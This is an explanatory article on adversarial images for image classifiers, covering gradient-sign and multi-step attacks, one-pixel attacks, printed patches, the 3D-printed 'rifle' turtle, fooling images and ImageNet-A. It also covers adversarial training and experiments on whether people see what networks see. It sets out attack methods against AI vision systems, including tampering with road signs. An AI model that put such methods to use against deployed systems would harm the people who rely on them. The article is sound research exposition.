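# Adversarial images: what people and networks see in them, and whether attention maps explain the errors

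## Adversarial images and how they are made

An adversarial image is one made or chosen so that an image classifier mislabels it. A classifier here is a trained network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Often a person sees nothing in the image that would suggest the wrong label. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a change too small to see switched a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". Other researchers have produced similar errors with one altered pixel, a printed sticker, a 3D-printed turtle, patterns that show no object, and unaltered photographs.

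Such errors are a security problem, since someone could tamper with a road sign that a car's camera has to read. They also matter to the study of human vision, because scientists use networks of the same kind to predict human behaviour and brain activity. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that errors this strange count against treating the networks as models of the human mind.

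### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. The network passes these through layers of multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between, and ends with one raw score, called a logit, for every label on its list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of the work on adversarial images, has 1,000 labels in its usual form, so a classifier trained on it produces 1,000 logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

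$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. The classifier answers with the label that has the highest probability, and researchers usually call that probability the classifier's confidence.

The probabilities over the list of labels always sum to one, and the list has no entry for "none of these". Even for an image of television static, the classifier must return one of its 1,000 labels, such as "armadillo" or "bagel". The formula also depends only on differences between logits, so a confidence of 99% means that one label scored far higher than the others. The image may still look nothing like the training photographs for that label.

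Many networks favor particular labels when shown static, rather than spreading their probability evenly across all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. The network gave one category a probability above 50% for 93.4% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%, and it labeled about half of these "frog".

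### Small changes to every pixel

A perturbed image starts as an ordinary picture $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker looks for an altered copy $x'$ within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a cap on how far any single input value may move:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is 1/255. Research on ImageNet often uses a budget of 4/255.

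The simplest way to spend the budget reuses a calculation from training. When engineers train a network, they compute how a cost $J$, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, would change with each of the network's weights. The same procedure can tell how $J$ would change with each pixel. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the sign of that answer:

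$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. Every input moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the cost. For the panda $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit file once the network had rescaled the pixel values.

An invented example makes it less surprising that so little is enough. Take a scorer that only multiplies each of 150,528 inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and let the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. Now move every input by 1/255, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each product rises by only about 0.00004, but they all rise together:

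$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If this score is the logit of one label and the other logits don't change, a shift of 5.9 multiplies that label's odds by about 365, which would raise a probability of 1% to about 79%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. With every weight at exactly 0.01 or −0.01, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.015. In general, the adversarial change raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, for $n$ inputs and mean absolute weight $m$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each pixel stays the same size.

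Goodfellow and colleagues ran the experiment on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation budget was large (0.25), but people can still read such digits easily. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, which looked unrelated to 3s and 7s to a human observer.

Deep networks are not linear scorers, but the 2014 argument was that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is exactly linear. If the strict version of the theory were true, an image and its perturbed copy would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in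 a random direction, so the strict version is false. Many small effects may still add up, since a score can keep rising across a boundary, but the invented scorer is best taken as an explanation of how tiny changes can accumulate, not as a full account of what happens inside a deep network.

Stronger attacks take many small steps instead of one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recompute the gradient after each step and, if the total change to the image exceeds the budget, move the image back to the nearest point within it.

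### A few pixels, a sticker, a turtle

The budget can also limit the number of pixels changed, without limiting how much each one changes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel per image. Their search began with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, combined them at random into new candidates, and kept a new one whenever it did better than its parent. It needed only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients. Changing one pixel changed the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and of 16.04% of ImageNet images on AlexNet, a network from 2012. These networks are old, and the wrong labels on ImageNet had an average confidence of only 22.91%.

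In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the change to the image. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a network labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker's pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective. They believe that a classifier, which must give one label to a scene containing several objects, learns to pick out the most conspicuous one, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

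The averaging comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who used it to make solid objects. Ordinary perturbations tend to stop working when the camera moves. So they searched for a surface texture $x'$ that gives the target label $y_t$ a high probability on average over random renderings $t$, which vary the viewpoint, distance and lighting, with a penalty on the average visible difference from the original texture $x$:

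$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

They 3D-printed a turtle designed to be labelled "rifle" and photographed it 100 times. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100 photographs. Fooling the network from every side requires more visible changes. In their simulations, the average colour change was about a hundred times larger for textured objects than for flat images.

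### Patterns that show no object

Fooling images are made without starting from a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them by simulated evolution. They repeatedly mutated images at random, showed them to AlexNet, and kept each one that scored higher for some label than any earlier image.

The results depended on how the images were encoded. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which mutate independently, and the resulting images look like coloured static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although images for 45 labels reached 99% or more. In the indirect encoding, a small separate network computes each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation can change the whole image. This encoding easily produces stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs. These images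 reached a median confidence of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

The patterned images often contain something of their label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution found features the network uses to tell labels apart, whether or not the rest of the object is present. Goodfellow and colleagues made fooling images for CIFAR-10 by adding a single gradient step to random noise, succeeding in 75.3% of attempts, and instead attributed the rich geometry of the evolved images to the search procedure. Both explanations can be partly right. The indirect encoding favours regular shapes, but that alone does not explain why the "baseball" image has stitches.

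Adding a "none of these" category sometimes makes a network harder to fool. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network with fooling images as a 1,001st category, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of similar retraining made no difference.

### Photographs that nobody altered

Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs selected because classifiers mislabel them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such images covering 200 ImageNet labels. They downloaded photographs from public websites and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. Graduate students then picked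 clear pictures of a single object from those that remained. For dragonflies, the network filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, a step that limited repeats of the same confusion left 1,452, and the students' selection left 80.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, whereas ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on the usual photographs for those labels. The team estimated that the students scored about 90%. This somewhat overstates how well people do, because the students had memorised the list of labels and had chosen the pictures for their clarity. The classifiers' wrong answers were also far from the correct label. They labelled different frames of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". DeiT-base, a network of a newer design, reached 28.2%, but that score dates from 2021 and does not represent current performance.

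### Transfer between networks

An adversarial image made for one network often causes errors in another. An attacker can therefore make the image using their own network and use it against one they cannot inspect. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by arguing that networks trained on the same task come to respond to similar directions of change in the image, and that a perturbation only needs to point roughly along such a direction. To test this, they perturbed images of digits to fool a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, the two classifiers gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

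Adversarial images often fail to transfer between networks, and they transfer less as the networks differ more. Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images on one network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights, where 64.4% kept their label. About one in five kept their label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design. The ImageNet-A images transferred more widely, and every network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on them scored far below its usual level.

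### Adversarial training and the position in 2026

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within the budget $\epsilon$, and $L$ is the training loss. The inner part is an attack that finds, for each training image, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, with their correct labels. The attack then runs again, because changing the weights changes which perturbations are worst. A network that withstands small perturbations, usually after such training, is called a robust model.

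In 2014, one-step training on handwritten digits cut the error rate on one-step perturbations from 89.4% to 17.9%. The multi-step version of 2017 kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks it was tested against. Some networks now exceed that on ImageNet, but the problem is still open. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models when each pixel can change by up to 4/255, or four brightness steps. The models classify between 50% and 84% of unaltered images correctly, and between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the strongest, a Swin-L network. Its accuracy falls from 79.7% on clean images to 62.3% under AutoAttack, so these small changes still overturn more than a fifth of its correct answers.

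The protection also covers only the changes in $S$. The formula does not cover stickers or unusual photographs, and on ImageNet-A the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (1.68% against 2.17%).

### Two questions about the errors

Researchers disagree about whether people can see any of what the network responds to in adversarial images. The stitches on the "baseball" suggest that they sometimes can, and the invisible change to the panda suggests that networks also use patterns that predict a label but people do not notice. Researchers also disagree about whether attention maps explain why the network gave the wrong label. These are heat maps laid over an image to show what the classifier's output depended on.

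Whether attention maps explain the errors depends on what people and networks see in the images, because a map only marks a place, and the reader has to say what is there. Hendrycks and colleagues printed heat maps beside some of their photographs and suggested that networks may confuse thin radiating lines with harvestmen, the long-legged relatives of spiders. The heat map shows only a bright region, and "thin radiating lines" is a person's description of what is there. If people can perceive what raised the score, a description like that may well be correct. But if a faint pattern spread over the whole photograph raised the score, a reader who looks at the bright region in a photograph of a panda, for example, will see fur and name the wrong cause.

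## The view that people can see what the network sees

Zhou and Firestone argue that adversarial images often contain real visual features of the objects that networks take them for, and that people can see those features too. They built their case on observations such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". People who call a fooling image meaningless usually do not know the network's label, and once they learn this one, the resemblance is hard to miss. Nguyen and colleagues had called some of their evolved images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but few researchers had checked such claims by experiment. In Zhou and Firestone's view, the errors look alien mainly because people have not been asked to choose a label, as the network had to.

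### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments, each with 200 new subjects (400 in the last). In seven of them, they told subjects about a machine that looks at pictures and names what they show, sometimes with surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer for each image. The foils, the wrong options shown beside the network's label, were usually labels that the network had given to other images in the same set. The people who made the images designed them only to fool a network, without human viewers in mind.

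| Experiment | Images | Network | Options | Subjects above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterned fooling images | AlexNet | Network's label or a random foil | 98% | 94% |
| 2 | The same 48 | AlexNet | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| 3a | The same 48 | AlexNet | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% |
| 3b | The same 48, with the question "What is this?" | AlexNet | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
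| 4 | 8 fooling images that look like television static | AlexNet | All 8 images, for a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 perturbed handwritten digits | LeNet | The nine digits other than the original | 89% | 73% |
| 6 | 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner | Inception V3 | Network's label or a random foil | 87% | 100% |
| 7 | 106 textured 3D objects, each from three viewpoints | Inception V3 | Network's label or a random foil | 83% | 78% |

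The last two columns count the subjects, or the images, whose agreement with the network exceeded the rate expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone preferred this measure because raw accuracy also depends on how hard people try, but it doesn't show how far above chance anyone was. For the first experiment they also report the average agreement, which was 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who knew the answer for just under half of the images and guessed at the rest would average the same.

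With 48 labels on the screen, a subject who guessed would match the network on an average of one image in 48, so two matches were enough to beat chance. About one guesser in four would get at least two. Since 88% of subjects did, guessing does not explain the result. But that figure gives little idea of how often subjects agreed with the network. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyzes the data and finds the agreement weak and highly variable.

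The second experiment was meant to rule out success through superficial matching. Someone offered "bagel" or "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob could choose "bagel" just because bagels are that colour. So Zhou and Firestone replaced the random foil with the label that AlexNet had ranked second, which for the blob was "pretzel", another curved golden thing. Most subjects still tended to choose the network's first choice. Agreement fell from 94% of images to 71%, which Zhou and Firestone also take as support for their view, because if people and the network rank labels in a similar way, people should choose the second-ranked label more often than a random one. However, the test rules out matching by colour only where the two labels share a colour, as bagels and pretzels do.

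Experiments 3a and 3b made the task more like the network's own. Subjects chose among all 48 labels at once, and for 63% of the images the network's label was among the five that people picked most often, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. Experiment 3b asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. Subjects chose the label they would give the image themselves, and the results hardly changed. This matters because people who are guessing a machine's answer might rely on their ideas about machines, while subjects in 3b had only the picture and the list of labels to go on.

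### Static, digits, corners and solid objects

The patterned images have distinct parts, such as the red stitches on the "baseball". The eight static images have almost none, though a close look at each reveals a small object-like cluster, often near the middle. In Experiment 4, subjects saw all eight static images together with one label, such as "robin", and five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best. They chose each image for its own label more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing, and in six cases the network's answer was also the most popular human answer.

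Zhou and Firestone argue that if the subjects' choices were treated as votes and put through a softmax, as a network does with its raw scores, the crowd would also look highly confident that a square of static is a robin. High confidence on such an image is therefore weak evidence that the network sees something people don't.

Subjects also improved with practice, with a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy. Zhou and Firestone take this as a sign that people could learn to read adversarial images. Elimination may explain part of the improvement, since all eight images stayed on view and a subject who had already matched one to "robin" could rule it out for "centipede".

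Unlike fooling images, perturbed digits have an original identity that competes with the network's answer. A "4" that a network reads as "7" still looks like a 4. The researchers who made the digits in Experiment 5 had found that people still read them as the original digits, and concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation. Zhou and Firestone instead asked which digit people would choose if they could not give their first impression. For 73% of the images, people picked the network's wrong digit more often than chance. The changes were noticeable, covering up to 14% of the pixels and often lying across important parts of the digit.

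The corner patches of Experiment 6 partly answer that complaint. They come from LaVAN, an attack that alters only about 2% of a photograph's pixels, near the border and away from the main object. It can make a network label a subway train "milk can". The LaVAN paper notes that the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target. Subjects who saw example photographs of milk cans and of the foil beat chance on all 22 images. Experiment 7 used renderings of 3D objects from the project that produced the "rifle" turtle, including an orange whose surface texture makes a network label it "power drill". People beat chance on 78% of these images.

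### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that few of their subjects would have named the objects unprompted. They doubt that people recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense, quickly and without a list of options. An obvious objection is that the labels let subjects guess cleverly, and that the experiments measured this guessing instead of perception.

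Their main answer is that looking like a thing differs from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, and a rubber duck looks much like a real duck, but neither fools anyone. People have separate concepts for the two cases, but a classifier must always pick a label from its list, so its output cannot show the difference. The golden blob does look like a bagel, or at least more like a bagel than like a roof. When a person calls it a meaningless pattern and AlexNet labels it a bagel, both may be responding to the same features, with the person judging what the image is and the label reflecting only what it looks like.

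They also defend the use of labels. People often need a hint to make sense of a blurred or sparse picture, and what they see after the hint is no less real. The network also has to choose from a fixed set of labels. Outside the laboratory, people may also know the options, as when a driver suspects that someone has tampered with the number on a speed limit sign. Finally, psychologists distinguish fast recognition from slow reasoning. The subjects may well have used slow reasoning, but nobody can make that distinction inside these networks, so it is not clear that AlexNet "recognises" a bagel in the blob in any richer sense than the subjects did.

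The argument is good against the claim that such errors are unintelligible. It is weaker evidence that people and networks work alike, since two systems can both prefer "bagel" to "roof" as the label for a golden blob while using quite different amounts of the information in it. Still, the task resembles reading an attention map, where the reader already knows the wrong label and looks for what might have prompted it. The foils are important because people are good at finding faces in clouds and could probably find some resemblance to any label. Subjects usually found more resemblance to the network's label than to the foil.

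### The panda and the limits of the eye

Zhou and Firestone don't extend the claim to every adversarial image. They doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda, even with only two labels to choose from. But they think such images challenge their view less than they seem to.

The practical reason is that such perturbations rarely survive a change of angle or size, so they would almost certainly not fool a car's camera. The more interesting reason is that the eye may not pick them up. A network receives pixel values as numbers, while a person receives light from a screen through a lens and a retina with limited sharpness and sensitivity to contrast. Some perturbations of the panda type are so small that they don't change any pixel value the monitor displays. A person may therefore fail to see the gibbon because the relevant information never reached the part of the brain that holds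 their idea of what gibbons look like, rather than because of the idea itself.

This leads them to what they call the "knowable noise" conjecture. It has three conditions:

- the attack produces noise that a physical sensor such as the eye can detect;
- the adversarial image is robust and transfers to other networks;
- the attacked system recognises a wide range of images as accurately as people do.

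When all of these conditions hold, the conjecture is that the attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target. One reason to believe this is that features that many networks share are more likely to be features of the object itself. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) had already pointed to examples. An ordinary perturbation looks like noise when enlarged, but when a photograph of a cat was altered so that a network would classify it as a computer from many angles, it developed parts that look like pieces of a computer. The toaster sticker, which had to work in many scenes, looks rather like a toaster.

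The words "tend to" make the conjecture hard to refute with a single image, and Zhou and Firestone expected exceptions. In their first experiment, people preferred a random label to the network's for 3 of the 48 images, and nobody could have predicted which three. Zhou and Firestone leave open whether an attack could produce only images of that kind. The conditions are also not necessary for people to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images transfer poorly between networks of different design, yet people deciphered most of the sample. A more useful test of the conjecture would vary transferability and measure whether human agreement rises with it, which none of the eight experiments did.

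### Predicting errors on ordinary photographs

Unaltered photographs have no added noise, and anyone can see what they show. The ones that Hendrycks and colleagues collected in ImageNet-A still fool many networks. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), by Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, examines whether untrained people can foresee errors on natural adversarial images like these. Its examples include a bird casting a shadow, which a network might label "sundial", and a straw beach umbrella, which it might label "broom".

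In the first of the five experiments, subjects accurately predicted which photographs machines would classify correctly and which they would get wrong. They could have done this just by spotting odd pictures, which are harder to classify, without knowing what the network would call them. A person can see that a straw umbrella is unusual, for example, without expecting the network to label it "broom". Experiments 2 to 4 therefore tested whether subjects could also anticipate how machines would misclassify the photographs, and they could.

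The first four experiments gave subjects two alternatives at a time. In the fifth, photographs appeared one by one in a continuous stream, as they might for someone monitoring a real system, and subjects could still anticipate the errors. The study suggests that this skill could help people supervise machines.

The distinction between looking like and looking to be fits these photographs well. A person can see that the straw umbrella looks like a broom while knowing that it is an umbrella. A classifier that weighs bristly straw heavily would mistake it for a broom. But a person can predict a mistake without sharing the perception behind it, as a teacher can predict a pupil's wrong answer. *When will AI misclassify?* is therefore better evidence that people can understand such errors than that they see what the network sees. The skill also probably doesn't extend to every case, since few people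 would have guessed the labels that the swimming alligator received.

### Images flashed for about 70 milliseconds

In all of these studies people had time to think. Elsayed and colleagues instead showed pictures only briefly, to try to make people misclassify them in the way that networks do. They reasoned that people make errors after a brief glimpse even on clean pictures, so a small extra influence becomes measurable. They also reasoned that a glimpse leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which run from later visual areas back to earlier ones, so its processing is closer to a network's single forward pass.

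*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* used ten networks at once to make its perturbations. An image that fools ten networks is more likely to fool another, and the hope was that it would also fool people. Each network had an artificial retina in front of it, a step that blurs the picture more towards the edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre. The paper searched for perturbations that made the networks give the target label a high probability.

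The size $\epsilon$ of each perturbation was 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is eight times the 4/255 common in ImageNet research and large enough for people to notice on the screen. People with unlimited time still generally gave the pictures their original labels, so the team regards any change of label as a mistake rather than a correct reading of an altered picture.

Thirty-eight subjects sat in a dim room and saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns to cut off further processing. They pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Some pictures were clean, and others carried a perturbation designed to make networks choose the other label of the pair, such as dog for a cat. A third set carried the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down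 version is a good control because, as noise, it is statistically almost the same as the upright one but has little effect on networks. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. The difference was clear for the cats and dogs and for the vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes ($p = 0.05$). Not every subject showed it. Of the 35 subjects who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright version, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

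The extra errors could still mean only that the perturbation made the images harder to identify, since anyone who failed to see a cat had to press "dog". A further condition therefore used images for which neither answer was right. Subjects might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" with a slightly larger $\epsilon$ of 40, and still had to press one of the two buttons. If the perturbation only made the image harder to identify, their choices would have been unrelated to its target. In all three pairs of classes, subjects chose the target more than half the time. The bias was reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly, which fits the idea that the influence is strongest before people have time to think.

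*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appears to be the same experiment, with 38 participants and the same number in each pairing. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), which psychologists would usually call medium-sized.

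As Zhou and Firestone point out, the study is in one way a weaker test of the view than their eight experiments of 2019, because Elsayed and colleagues built a model of the eye into their attack, whereas the images used in 2019 were designed only to fool a network. The study is a stronger test in another way, because nobody asked the subjects to think about machines or look for a resemblance, only to say what was in the image.

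### Two versions of one picture, with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several members of the 2018 team, had two doubts about the flashed images. The perturbations were much larger than those that first made adversarial images famous. The noise might also have caused some of the extra errors by happening to cover a part of the animal that helps identify it, which the upside-down version would not cover. With no time limit, 50 other people also made somewhat more errors when sorting the perturbed pictures of cats and dogs than the controls (13.5% against 8.9%), so this covering may explain part of the original effect.

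They therefore designed a task that people could not answer from the original picture alone. People saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a named thing. The noise changed no pixel value by more than 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. If it had no effect on people's choices, they would pick each version half of the time.

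The team ran this task in three forms, with nearly 400 people in each:

- In Experiment 2 both versions came from, say, a photograph of a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident in "cat" and the other made them less confident, and people had to say which looked more cat-like. They chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. The weakness is that one version may simply have looked sharper.
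- Experiment 3 started from a photograph of something else. One version carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points. People might have chosen whichever image looked more distorted, but a further control suggested that they did not.
- In Experiment 4 the two versions had different targets, for example an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which was more cat-like and others which was more truck-like. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

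Experiment 4 is the most convincing of these. People saw the same two omelettes whichever question they had to answer, and their choices shifted with the question. Sharpness, contrast and general ugliness cannot explain that shift, because they stay the same whether the question is about trucks or cats. The task is odd, though, because neither omelette looks anything like a cat. Participants may have understood the question in different ways, but such confusion would more likely hide an effect than create one.

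The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was already reliable at 2 steps out of 255. At that size, the average shift was about a fifth of the spread between participants ($d$ between 0.18 and 0.20 in the three experiments). The result did not depend on a small group of unusual images, and people were no more sensitive to perturbations that stood out, such as textures added to a plain sky. Even at 16 steps, people who had to name a single picture made relatively few errors, so the perturbations had not turned it into a picture of something else.

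These results go further than the knowable noise conjecture. Zhou and Firestone had set aside tiny perturbations because the eye may never register them, but people evidently do register some trace of a change of 2 steps, which is close to the size of the change in the panda. The results don't establish that people sense a gibbon in the panda, though. Goodfellow and colleagues made that image in a single step against one network, while Veerabadran and colleagues used groups of networks in their main experiments, and perturbations that fool a whole group may contain more of what people respond to.

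To explore what people and networks might have in common, the team also compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, much as early visual areas are thought to do. A self-attention network can relate any patch of the picture to any other and is not based on the anatomy of the brain. Perturbations from both swayed people slightly, with 51.5% of choices in the expected direction for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the self-attention network. When people chose directly between the two kinds of perturbation at 16 steps, they found the self-attention version more like the target on roughly 60% of trials. Those perturbations had more structure along the edges of objects, and people's preferences were weakly related to how much edge structure the noise contained.

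Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks have both learned fine statistical regularities in natural images, and that the perturbations exploit some of the same ones. They conclude that similarity between the network's design and the brain's is not the main explanation. Their reading is reasonable, but the experiments do not identify the regularities. Edge structure is the only concrete candidate, and its correlation with people's choices was just 0.16.

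### A small effect beside a large one

The main objection to this evidence is that the effect is much smaller in people than in networks. In Experiment 4, with changes of up to 2 steps, people chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, 2 points above the chance level of 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3% of trials, about 35 points above chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues report this comparison themselves and do not claim that people are fooled the way networks are. They mention that inattentive participants pull the average towards 50%, but call this a minor factor. The arithmetic supports this, since people would have to ignore the screen on about 94% of trials to reduce a 35-point effect to 2 points. They give more weight to what the networks lack, including the variety of human visual experience, tasks other than classification, an explicit sense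 of depth and of separate objects, and feedback connections. Each of these has made networks harder to fool in some studies.

Defenders of the view can accept the numbers and still hold that people and networks respond to the same signal. On this account, the photograph contains a strong signal for "omelette" and a faint one for "cat". People follow the strong signal almost completely, so the faint one shows up only when the experiment excludes the strong one. A network gives more weight to the faint one. If that is right, people and networks differ in how much weight they give the faint signal, and it would be wrong to say that people have a blind spot for it.

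The evidence for a shared signal is modest. If people and networks respond to the same thing in the noise, the images that bias a network most should also bias people most. Across images, the correlations between the human bias and that of an independent network were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These are reliably above zero but leave most of the variation between images unexplained.

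The faint signal also does little to explain why a network went wrong. Elsayed and Mozer, two members of the team, write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They think weak brain activity can tip a decision without reaching awareness. A subject in the 2019 experiments could at least point to the red stitches and say that they look like a baseball's. Someone who picks the more cat-like omelette slightly more often than chance cannot say what is cat-like about it, and a heat map marking the right part of the omelette would not enable them to.

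## The view that agreement between people and networks is weak

Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, psychologists at the University of Bristol, think people and networks agree only weakly, even on the fooling images that gave Zhou and Firestone some of their best results. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) presents their reanalysis of the 2019 data and five new experiments. They accept that people did better than chance, but argue that the margins were small, that some images accounted for most of the agreement, and that people often used a colour or a shape to rule out wrong options. They conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways.

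Chaz Firestone was one of the paper's reviewers, and the journal published his objections with the team's answers. He argued that most of the new results fit what he and Zhou had said.

### Counting subjects and averaging answers

In the experiments with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone count the subjects who beat chance, so a subject with two matches counts the same as one with 48. They also include half of the subjects with exactly one match, the average expected from guessing.

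The Bristol team worked out how many blindfolded subjects would pass this test. If someone picks labels at random, the number of matches $k$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

About 36% of blindfolded subjects would get no match, 37.2% would get one, 18.6% two and 6% three, and few would get more. About 26% would therefore get two or more. Adding half of those with one match, or nearly 19%, means that about 45% of blindfolded subjects would count as agreeing with the network.

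The reported figures, 88% and 90%, are about twice as high. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched the network on 24 or more of the 48 images.

The team prefers to report the average share of images on which a subject chose the network's label. Zhou and Firestone had given this figure only for their first experiment, but the table lists it for all eight. The last column converts each average $a$ into the share of answers that people would need to know if they guessed the rest. This share is $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the average expected from guessing alone.

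| Experiment | Task | Mean agreement | Guessing | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooling images, random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| 2 | Fooling images, network's second choice as foil | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| 3a | Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 3b | The same, asked "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 4 | Static images, eight options | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 5 | Perturbed digits, nine options | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
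| 6 | Photographs with a corner patch, random foil | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | Textured 3D objects, random foil | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Experiments 1 and 3a used the same 48 images, yet people seem to know 48% of the answers in one and 8% in the other. If they either knew an answer or didn't, the two figures would be close. More likely they had partial information, enough to reject many labels but not enough to settle on one. Firestone offered another reason for the low score, which is that subjects often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read all 48 labels on the screen. He and Zhou had called the task "taxing and unnatural". The team concentrated on this task because it comes closest to the network's own.

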